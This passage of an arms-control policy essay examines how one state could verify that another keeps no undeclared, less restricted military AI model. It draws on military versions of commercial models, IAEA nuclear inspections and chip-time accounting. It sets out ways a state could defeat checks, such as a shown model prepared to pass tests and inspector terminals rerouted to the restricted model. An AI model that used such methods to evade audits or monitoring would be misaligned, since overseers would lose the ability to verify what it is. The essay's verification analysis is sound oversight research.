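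Audits also start from a claim about a particular service. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a trusted auditor prepares a secret list of words for each model in an agreed set, along with a small add-on that makes the model favour those words when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor later counts the words in a summary to check that it fits the model the provider claims to be running. If it does not, the auditor can work out which other model in the set fits best.

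This could work well for the models that A declared, but a second model would not be on the list, and the auditor would never receive a summary from it.

### How much B learns from a pass

A successful test gives B little evidence about whether A has a second model. The numbers in this example are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on their exact values. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 30% chance that A has a second model. If A has none, the model it shows passes B's tests 95% of the time, because even an honest developer makes mistakes. If A does have one, the model it shows passes 99% of the time, because a cheater prepares that model more carefully.

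Imagine 1,000 states in A's position. Of the 300 with a second model, 297 pass. Of the 700 without one, 665 pass. That makes 962 passes, of which 297 come from cheaters:

chance of a second model after a pass = 297 / 962 ≈ 31%

After A passes the most thorough test B can run, B should be very slightly more worried about a second model than before. A failure would have lowered the chance of a second model to about 8%, because most of the states that fail are honest but careless. B would hardly welcome a failure, though, because it would mean that the shown model itself was willing to attack.

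Now suppose that B does not test the model at all and instead searches A's territory for signs of a second one, by whatever means it has. The search finds a second model 60% of the time if there is one, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, 120 of the 300 cheaters are still undetected, alongside all 700 honest states:

chance of a second model after an empty search = 120 / 820 ≈ 15%

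The search halves B's estimate even though it misses four cheaters in ten. What counts is how much more likely the result is if there is no second model than if there is one. An empty search is certain in the first case and has a 40% chance in the second. A pass has a 95% chance in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so it hardly separates them. The same holds if B starts out more trusting or more suspicious:

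| B's estimate beforehand | After the shown model passes | After the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 31% | 15% |
| 60% | 61% | 38% |

A cheating state's shown model would probably pass more often than an honest state's only model. A state with one model has to use it for everything, including its own defence, and will be reluctant to make it refuse too much. A state with a second model loses nothing by making the shown one refuse at the slightest hint of an attack. Harder tests don't help either. If they brought the honest state's pass rate down to 80% and the cheater's to 95%, a pass would raise B's estimate from 30% to about 34%. A government that plans to break its promise might instead put less work into the refusals, and the shown model would then fail more often. If it passed only 80% of the time, a pass would lower B's estimate to about 27%.

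The argument for searching is weaker than the example suggests, because nobody has measured how often a search for a second model would succeed. A search might well find a separate full training run 60% of the time, but it would do much worse against a fine-tuned copy on a few machines. If it found such a copy only 10% of the time, finding nothing would lower B's estimate from 30% to 28%, which is not much better than testing the shown model.

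If the search also raised false alarms for one honest state in ten, an alarm would be right only 72% of the time, and B would have to decide whether to end the agreement on that basis. Repeating the search helps only if the second search could find what the first missed. Two independent searches that each succeed 60% of the time would bring the 30% down to about 6%. But if the first search failed because A's machines are underground, a second search of the same kind would probably fail too.

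### Sampling A's AI in ordinary use

B could reply that the Volkswagen case suggests a better test. The team in California measured the cars in traffic instead of in a laboratory, so B should test the AI that A actually uses, outside A's demonstration room.

This would work for services open to the public and for models that A's companies sell abroad. If A says that the restricted model answers questions on its tax office's website, B's officials can visit the website like anyone else, and A will find it hard to pick them out. The questions in the audits above look harmless, because some just ask for a random number or an obscure fact. A could try to imitate the restricted model's answers to every such question, but Bruckner points out that a provider who managed this would be more or less running the advertised model. B needs a reference copy of the restricted model to compare the answers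 with, and could ask for one as a condition of the agreement.

A's armed forces, however, would run their AI on classified networks, which foreigners cannot reach. Every audit method described above requires the auditor to send questions and read the answers. B could not do this, because it cannot buy an account on a military network, whereas the team in California needed only a car that was on sale and a public road.

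A might offer B a terminal on the network. But the network's operators would know which terminal B was using and could connect it to the restricted model while every other terminal ran something else, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently on the test rollers than on the road. Signed statements from the hardware about which weights it is running, described in a later section, could narrow this gap, but only on machines that B's checks cover.

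B would do better if its inspector could walk into a base unannounced and pick terminals at random. Suppose A's military has 200 terminals and five of them run the second model. An inspector who tests 20 at random has about a 41% chance of hitting at least one of the five. But few governments would let a foreigner sit down at their military's computers. The inspector also has to draw the 20 from a list that A supplies. If the five terminals are in a building that is not on the list, the inspector will miss them even after testing every terminal listed.

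## Military versions of commercial AI models

A's officers may well use a different model from the one on the tax office's website, even if nobody set out to deceive B. AI companies in the United States already build separate versions of their models for the government, and Anthropic says publicly that its government version refuses less in some situations. No state has yet made the promise that A makes to B, so these models don't break one, but they show how a second model comes about and how much of it outsiders get to see.

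### Claude Gov

Anthropic offers its Claude Gov models only to US national security agencies that work in classified environments. Agencies were already using the models when Anthropic announced them in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, which lists as one of their advantages that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This has an innocent explanation, since analysts who read secret documents need a model that will process them. Anthropic says the models went through the same safety testing as all its others, but it does not list the requests they still refuse.

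In 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes three layers of protection around the commercial version of Claude and what remains of them in the military version.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
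|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Separate models, which refuse less with classified material |
| Live monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | The full set of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

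As of January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Neither ban would help a country in B's position. An officer planning to hack a foreign grid operator could have stayed within the policy, although the model might still have refused.

B could not get its assurance from the company either. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It can only train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Even if Anthropic's staff told B everything they knew, they could describe only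 the model they had delivered, not what the military was doing with it.

Anthropic also publishes a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The January 2026 version covers only its mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic says in it that some models trained for specialised uses do not fully fit. Claude Gov is not a general-access model, so a foreign government could not rely on the constitution to predict when Claude Gov would refuse a request.

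One government can use a commercial model and its military version at the same time. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial Claude while the Pentagon was using Claude Gov. The commercial model refused some of the CDC's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. An inspector who tested the CDC's model would have found that the government was really using Claude, but would have learned very little about the Pentagon's model.

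### The dispute over "any lawful use"

To reduce limits further, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". The following month the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told company executives that the military wanted their models on networks at every level of classification, as The Decoder reported in *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters. Military officials argued that companies should not add limits beyond those in US law.

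Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without restrictions.

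Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the label. Congress had created the power to apply this label in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. In the Pentagon's four-page justification, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation.

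The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. In August 2026 the California court struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and a government lawyer said the Pentagon intended to finish phasing it out by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

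On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

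According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the appeals ruling, the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. They also cited occasions when the model had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. A promises B a model that refuses its own government. If A's military saw refusals as the Pentagon does, it would have a strong motive to get a second model without them, even if it had no wish to attack B.

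The comparison is limited because Hegseth complained that a private company was seizing "veto power" over military operations. A government might feel differently about restrictions it negotiated itself and could have its own staff train into the model. But its officers would still want a model that worked in every situation the treaty had not foreseen.

### ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added two more military versions of commercial models to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform: OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and SpaceXAI's Grok for Government. The platform had opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

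Both new models handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon described routine uses such as market research and supply-chain management, and said that ChatGPT Mil was "tailored to warfighter needs". Much of the difference from the consumer product may be in how data is handled. ChatGPT Mil keeps its data inside the Pentagon's environment, and OpenAI does not train on it. It is unclear from the Pentagon's announcement whether the weights differ from those of the public ChatGPT or whether the military version refuses fewer requests.

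Military versions of commercial AI models have looser terms of use. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI signed up to GenAI.mil in February, the parties lifted many of its usual usage restrictions but kept some safeguards, and Google and xAI, which then ran Grok, made similar agreements. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* reports that Google and OpenAI now allow "any lawful government purpose". Changing the terms does not change the model, so it may still refuse permitted requests or answer prohibited ones.

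OpenAI made a separate agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's account, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, quotes a clause against deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons or nationals". Like Anthropic's restriction on surveillance, the clause protects Americans but not people in a country like B.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

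One phrase in a contract document suggests that the Pentagon wanted to change the models themselves as well as the terms. The document became public after The Intercept, a news site, sued for the military's contracts with AI companies under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people demand government records. The site describes the lawsuit in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Its request covered only final, signed documents and explicitly excluded drafts.

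The files included a version, numbered P00003, of an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million over two years. It required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The agreement did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. Another document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, indicated that the company had agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

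An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract did not contain it. None of the released files was marked as a draft.

The Intercept also asked the government whether the document was part of the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official suggested that the file might be a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but did not say when.

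The Pentagon last said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This is narrower than OpenAI's denial because it leaves open what an earlier contract contained. The signed contract could settle the matter, but neither side has released it. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that both were withholding the contract for classified networks. The government later released a version of that agreement in which the Mission Models section had the same heading, but it had blacked out all the text beneath it.

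The Pentagon very likely asked for a model that rarely refuses, because OpenAI's own denial attributes the wording to the Pentagon. Whether OpenAI agreed is disputed. The signature of 6 February and the lawyer's first answer suggest that it did, while the company's flat denial and the lawyer's retraction suggest that the Pentagon released the wrong file. Resolving this would not show which model the military runs, because a company can build a model that seldom refuses without a clause requiring it, or leave such a clause in a contract and never build the model.

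Journalists in the United States can sue the defence department for its contracts, but in this case they obtained only a disputed phrase and a page of blacked-out text. The Intercept is also in a copyright lawsuit with OpenAI, which gives OpenAI little reason to help it. B would have to work from abroad and could expect even less cooperation, especially if A had no law allowing such suits.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

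A company can also offer a less restricted version of a model without training a new one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. A could change the safeguards on its military's machines in the same way, though Anthropic does so openly.

If B tested only the more restricted version, it could not tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the weights. B should insist on testing that version with every filter switched off, although it still would not learn where else A runs the weights or with what instructions.

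An earlier Mythos model is another example of how little outsiders may learn from an official ban about whether a model is being used. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work and gave some government partners access. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which runs US signals intelligence, began deploying it that month. Weeks earlier, the president had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though the order was already being challenged in court.

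### Open-weight models in the Chinese military

The best-known Chinese case is ChatBIT, a model meant to help with intelligence work and operational decisions. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper describing how researchers, including some from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research institute, built it. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight version of Llama, which the American company Meta had made available for anyone to download, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

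Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce this once it had published the model. Satellite images and electricity records would not have revealed a project as small as ChatBIT. Its makers wrote a paper about it, which is how outsiders know about it, but they did not say whether the army had put it into service.

Chinese developers have since published strong models. In October 2025 Reuters described Chinese military procurement notices for systems that use DeepSeek's models. It also described a military vehicle with DeepSeek's AI from the state arms maker Norinco. The notices may not reflect what the army uses, but they are better evidence than the ChatBIT paper that its interest goes beyond a few researchers. Since DeepSeek publishes its weights, a Chinese army unit can run the models on its own machines without the company knowing.

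### What an outsider could have noticed

No treaty prohibits a state from keeping a less restricted model for its military or requires it to declare one. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, does not cover national defence. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Governments have discussed military AI in talks covered in a later section, but those talks have not created a duty to disclose such models.

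Everything known about these models therefore comes from company announcements, lawsuits, research papers and procurement records. The table assigns each example to one of the four routes to a second model. The assignment is a judgement where a company or government has not explained how it made the model.

| Example | Likely route | What an outsider could have noticed | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
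| Claude Gov | Fine-tuned copy, with changed safeguards | An announcement after agencies had started using it, then court records | What it still refuses, and the military's prompts |
| ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government | Changed safeguards, possibly a fine-tuned copy | Press releases and user numbers | Whether the weights or the refusals differ |
| OpenAI "Mission Models" | Fine-tuned copy, if they exist | One phrase in a released document | The signed contract, and whether anyone built them |
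| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Changed safeguards | Anthropic's public releases | How customers with the looser version use it |
| ChatBIT | Model from elsewhere, then fine-tuned | A research paper | Whether the army uses it |
| Systems built on DeepSeek | Model from elsewhere | Tenders and an arms maker's publicity | Which units run them, and with what changes |

As far as outsiders can tell, none of these examples involved a separate full training run, which is the only route that leaves a large physical trace. The military versions get their capabilities from models that companies had trained for ordinary customers. If B watched only for huge new data centres, it would probably have missed all of them.

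The American examples are also easier to notice than A's second model would be. Companies publicise military work because it attracts customers and investors, and the dispute with Anthropic became public largely because the company could sue its own government. A state that used its own laboratory would have no supplier to publicise the work or sue. Even so, an army that adopts a model widely has to buy it, test it and train people to use it, which leaves contracts, test reports and manuals. B could ask to see these records, but a cyber unit that fine-tuned a copy for itself might produce hardly any.

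## Nuclear declarations in North Korea and South Africa

B could also ask A for a written declaration of which models its government holds, how A made each one and who uses it. A could omit its second model, so B would need a way to detect the omission. The IAEA faced this problem twice in the early 1990s. North Korea's account of its plutonium did not fit the evidence. South Africa declared its enriched uranium, and after two years of checking, the agency found no reason to think that anything was missing.

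A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and send the agency an initial report on its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors focus most on plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), the materials that can fuel a bomb.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea sent its initial report in May 1992. According to an IAEA account on a United Nations website, North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a small reactor's damaged fuel rods. To recover plutonium from used fuel, workers dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which leaves radioactive liquid waste. North Korea said it had done this in a single campaign in 1990, at a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It let inspectors sample both the plutonium and the waste.

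Such samples preserve part of the material's history in their isotopes, which are variants of an element that differ in weight. In a reactor, uranium turns into plutonium-239, and the longer the fuel stays in, the more of this becomes plutonium-240. Chemical separation does not change the ratio between the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that plutonium-240 makes up 2% of the plutonium in the vault and 4% of the plutonium traces in the waste. The two cannot have come from the same batch of fuel, whatever the operators recorded. Separation also removes americium, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 slowly decays. The amount that has built up shows roughly when the separation took place.

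The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how, by July 1992, the results no longer fitted North Korea's account. The plutonium matched neither the fuel history North Korea had given nor the waste. The agency's analyses pointed to several separation campaigns, and so to more plutonium than North Korea had declared. Nobody could tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. The difference mattered because the IAEA estimated that 40 to 50 kilograms would be enough for five to ten warheads.

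North Korea had agreed to the sampling voluntarily. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former IAEA officials recall that the North Koreans did not know how much the samples could reveal. The IAEA had only just acquired the technique for its inspections in Iraq.

To find out how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, inspectors needed to sample the rest of the waste. They suspected that some of it was at two undeclared sites in the Nyongbyon nuclear complex. North Korea let them visit one briefly in September 1992, but they saw only what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level. The agency showed its board satellite images of a waste area that North Korea had since covered with earth and planted with trees,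 according to PNNL. Analysts recognised the layout because Iraq had a similar waste site from the same supplier, Russia.

North Korea refused to let inspectors return. It argued that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme, and that the IAEA should not have used information from another country. The agency replied that it had no interest in the military side of the sites, but that a state could not put a place off limits just by calling it military.

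On 9 February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection, which its safeguards agreements allow when a state's information is inadequate. Its board backed the request, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and declared that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The UN Security Council called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but it allowed the inspectors who returned in August to do only part of their work. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), it then demanded an apology for the special inspection request.

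The reactor's fuel rods were another record of its past operation. In May 1994, as North Korea was unloading them, Blix, the IAEA's director general, warned that within days the agency would lose its chance to select rods for measurement (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Without those rods, it could no longer verify how much plutonium North Korea had produced. Later that year the United States negotiated a freeze of the plants, which the IAEA monitored without having determined that amount.

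The samples showed that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but not what was missing from it. The inspectors could detect the error because the declared plutonium and waste carried traces of work that North Korea had not declared.

### South Africa's uranium balance

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991 and sent in its initial report six weeks later. By then it had secretly built six nuclear weapons, started a seventh and dismantled them all. It had melted down the highly enriched uranium from their cores and declared it in the report without mentioning the weapons. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the inventory was complete.

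South Africa had made its HEU in a pilot enrichment plant. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one, called the tails. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys U-235, so the amounts must balance:

U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the enriched product + U-235 in the tails

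If inspectors know how much U-235 is in the feed and the tails, they can calculate how much should be in the product and compare that with the state's declaration. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "apparent" discrepancies in this balance for the pilot plant and for a larger plant that made low-enriched fuel for power stations.

The agency did not publish the size of the gap, but Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, worked it out from South African statements. The plant's staff had measured the HEU carefully but had neither weighed nor assayed the tails accurately. The average U-235 content of the tails was 0.456%, with an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 0.071 percentage points. Spread over South Africa's estimate of 370,643 kilograms of tails, this came to:

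0.00071 × 370,643 kg ≈ 263 kg of U-235

*Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) reports that the seven weapon cores held 385 kilograms of HEU, or 55 kilograms each. Each core therefore contained a little under 50 kilograms of U-235, and the measurement error in the tails could have hidden enough U-235 for about five more cores. The actual discrepancy was smaller. South African officials had said that two standard deviations, or 526 kilograms, was over five times the discrepancy. From this, Cochran inferred a discrepancy of between 88 and 105 kilograms, which would still have been enough for about two weapons.

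The inspectors reduced the gap by reconstructing how the plant had run. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but South Africa still had many dating back to the mid-1970s. The team compared product registers with data on which stages of the plant had been working and on electricity consumption, the latter available from 1980. According to PNNL, one inspector reconstructed fifteen years of operations with a hand calculator. South Africa would not let the records leave the country but allowed the team to take samples, and laboratories in several countries independently dated the paper and ink. That inspector never doubted that the records were authentic, because he had come to recognise the habits of the people who wrote them.

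In September 1992 the team reported that it had found "no evidence" that the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete. It had also visited an air force range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence that anyone had used the range to test nuclear devices. On 24 March 1993 President de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons, and the agency learned that the government had prepared two shafts at Vastrap for underground tests. The team's finding about Vastrap was literally true, since no test had taken place. A former team member claims in PNNL's recordings that the agency would have had to raise the matter anyway, because South Africa had made far more HEU than its research reactor needed, but the 1992 report does not mention a weapons programme.

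### How inspectors checked the disclosed programme

After the announcement, the agency added weapons experts to the team, and its work became easier to check against concrete evidence. South Africa's atomic energy corporation had supplied HEU to Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons. Inspectors audited the transfers in both directions and, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), concluded that Armscor had returned all of it. Albright puts the amount sent to the weapons programme at about 478 kilograms. The cores contained 385 kilograms, about 88 kilograms became scrap that the programme recycled, and about 6 kilograms were lost.

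The team also compared serial numbers on surviving weapon parts with the logbooks for each device, and two of its members spent about four days in a vault checking papers against each other. In July 1993 inspectors watched South Africa fill the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete. Some records no longer existed, nobody had documented how the first device was dismantled, and there were no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the programme.

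By September 1993 the team had studied thousands of operating records and had "substantially" reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The team thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced matched the declaration. It had not yet explained the lower-priority discrepancy at the other plant. According to Albright, the agency and South Africa then spent years measuring traces of HEU in thousands of waste drums, and these traces added a relatively small amount to the total.

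The team had less success with documents. By the day before de Klerk's announcement, South Africa had destroyed most of its classified papers. The inspectors cross-checked the remaining records, then trucked them into the desert and burned them so that nobody could use them to build the weapons again. When asked about copies, the former head of the team says in PNNL's recordings that there might be some: "we don't know". His team could account for the uranium to within a tolerance because a kilogram of it can only be in one place at a time. It could not do the same for drawings because they can be copied, and a model's weights are more like drawings in this respect.

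### Why the agency could believe a negative result

Finding nothing in South Africa was stronger evidence than finding nothing in North Korea would have been, because the agency had a better chance of finding anything hidden in South Africa. The same principle applies to B's search for a second model. South Africa opened every place the team asked to see, including some that were not on its list. By September 1993 the agency had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections there, and it had a written promise of access at any time and to any place. North Korea closed the two places where the missing waste might have been.

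Cooperation alone proved little. South Africa cooperated in 1992 while still hiding its former weapons programme, and it never showed inspectors the shipping documents for some imported uranium, to protect its suppliers. Its help mattered because it gave inspectors records they could have used to prove it wrong. A forger would have had to make about ten years of electricity readings agree with the uranium registers and the physical stock, and any inspector could have asked for another month's figures without warning.

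### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

These cases, along with Iraq, convinced the IAEA that it needed wider powers. Before the 1991 Gulf War, according to PNNL, its inspectors had access to only four places at Iraq's main nuclear research centre, which had hundreds of buildings and was where every part of Iraq's weapons programme had begun. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their safeguards agreements. States that accept it must declare more, including research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples there.

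If a state has both agreements in force and the IAEA's evaluation finds no problem, the agency may draw the "broader conclusion". As quoted in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, it found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" and "on this basis" concluded that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. South Africa adopted the protocol in 2002 and first received this conclusion in the agency's statement for 2010, almost two decades after its initial report.

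The IAEA reports that it looked for undeclared nuclear material in a state and found no sign of any, then makes a judgement that it revisits each year. It does not claim to have proved that there is none. The conclusion covers nuclear material and activities, so a state could receive it and still keep bomb drawings. It also does not predict what the state will do next. For a state without the protocol, the agency normally concludes only that the declared material has stayed in peaceful use.

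A former inspector in PNNL's recordings argues that no declaration can be full, final and complete, because nobody can know every detail and most details do not matter. In 1997 the agency told the Security Council that it had a "coherent picture" of Iraq's programme, against which it could check new information. B could hope for a similar picture from A, but would have to decide how many unresolved questions it would accept.

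### A declaration for state A

The table contains a draft declaration that would give B something similar to work with. No state has made such a declaration. The last two columns are judgements about what inspectors might find and how much of that evidence a small second model, such as a fine-tuned copy, would leave behind.

| Line | What A would declare | What could contradict it | Residue from a small second model |
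|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Every model above an agreed capability that the government holds, including downloaded ones | Contracts, manuals, or a service whose answers match no declared model | Weak |
| Versions | Every fine-tuned copy, with its filters and system prompt | Job logs and test reports | Weak |
| Parent models | The model each version came from, and where that parent is now | Comparison of the two sets of weights | None, unless B gets the file |
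| Weight fingerprints | A short code calculated from each file | B's own calculation from the same file | None |
| Deleted models | What A deleted, when, and who watched | Backups or a surviving copy | None |
| Training runs | Date, place, chips and compute for each run | Electricity data, job logs and chip time | Strong for a full run, weak for fine-tuning |
| Chips | Type, serial number and location of every chip | Manufacturers' sales records, visits to the buildings | Strong for many chips, weak for a few |
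| Users | Units with access and the number of accounts | Access logs, training courses and interviews | Weak |

The weight fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing even one weight changes the string, so B can confirm that the model it tests is the one A declared. B learns nothing from the list of fingerprints about files that A left off.

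The line for parent models allows the check most like the comparison of plutonium and waste. A fine-tuned copy usually stays numerically close to the model it came from, so B could check whether the restricted model descends from the base model that A declared. A would also have to account for the base model, which would be a convenient starting point for a second model. But B can compare only the files it has. Inspectors in North Korea could tell that undeclared plutonium existed without a sample of it, because the samples of declared plutonium and waste did not match. B could not detect an undeclared copy from the restricted model in this way.

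Job logs could produce a mismatch like North Korea's. Suppose the software that assigns work to A's chips numbers every job, and A hands over the records for jobs 4,101 and 4,103. B would know that A had left out job 4,102, but not whether it was a crashed test or the training of a second model. The IAEA similarly knew that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but could not tell whether it left out grams or kilograms of plutonium. If A refused to explain, B might, like the agency, be unable to find out what was missing.

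Unlike South Africa's paper records, digital logs have no ink that inspectors could date, and A could rewrite them quickly. If A gave B a digital fingerprint of the logs at the end of each day, B could detect later changes. A could still write false entries on the day itself or run the second model on machines that kept no logs.

### Chip time and the other residues

The table compares what each kind of programme leaves behind.

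| Trace | Nuclear material | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | A kilogram taken from the vault is missing there | Copying a file leaves the original unchanged |
| What must balance | U-235 in and U-235 out | Hours of chip time available and hours used |
| By-products | Waste and tails that keep their isotopic signature | Intermediate versions and logs that A can delete |
| After destruction | The melted-down metal remains to be weighed | A deleted file leaves nothing to weigh |
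| Purchases | Suppliers' sales records | Chip makers' sales records |

Chip time is the closest thing AI has to a conserved quantity, because a chip can do only a day's work in a day. If B knows how many chips A has, it can ask what each of them was doing, and the answers have to add up, as the next section explains. In South Africa, the biggest errors came from the tails, which nobody had measured carefully because they were worth so little. This suggests that the weakest part of a chip-time balance would be the everyday running of A's declared models in offices and ministries. That work would take up most of A's chip time, and a small error in measuring it could hide the fine-tuning of a copy.

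The balance also depends on knowing how many chips there are. In Iraq, inspectors noted the serial numbers of the equipment they found and asked the manufacturers what else they had sold there. According to PNNL, if a company reported selling five machines and inspectors had seen one, they went back and asked for the other four. B could do the same with AI chips, which come from a small number of suppliers, but records of sales to A would not include smuggled chips or those A rents abroad.

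The IAEA also learned from its inspections in Iraq the value of interviewing weapons programme staff. It is harder to count people than records, but it is also harder to erase what they know. Even if A trained a second model with only a handful of engineers, somebody assigned them the work, and other people may have noticed that they were missing from their usual projects. B could compare the staff list with the declared training runs and ask who had worked on what. Those who knew about a second model would have strong reasons to keep quiet, so interviews would work better if A let B choose whom to interview and promised not to punish them.

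A could not fully account for its past, even if it wanted to. Suppose it admitted to having once trained a model without refusals and said it had deleted every copy. South Africa was able to show where the uranium from its bombs had gone, and according to Polity's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024), it still has a stock of HEU declared to the IAEA. A would have only a log entry and the word of the people who watched the deletion. The admission would still help B a little, since B would know what kind of model to look for and which engineers to ask about it.

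Inspectors in South Africa had the operating data they needed because the plant's managers happened to keep papers for ten years longer than the rules required. B should not count on similar luck, so A would have to start keeping its logs, chip inventories and staff records before it knew which of them B would ask to see, and ideally before it made the promise.

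## Counting training compute

To balance A's chip time, B first has to work out how much computing A's chips could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes similar accounts for cloud companies, which would report twice a year how much compute each customer had used. It gives this formula:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

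Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is usually well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

B would then compare what A's chips could have done with what A says they did:

chip time available = declared use + unexplained remainder

If A trained or ran a second model on chips that B knows about, that work is either in the remainder or disguised as declared use. B therefore has to check that the declared work took place and make the remainder too small for a second model.

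### What fits in the remainder

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose A has 100,000 H100 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) and runs them at 35% utilisation. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform:

10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 2,592,000 × 100,000 ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

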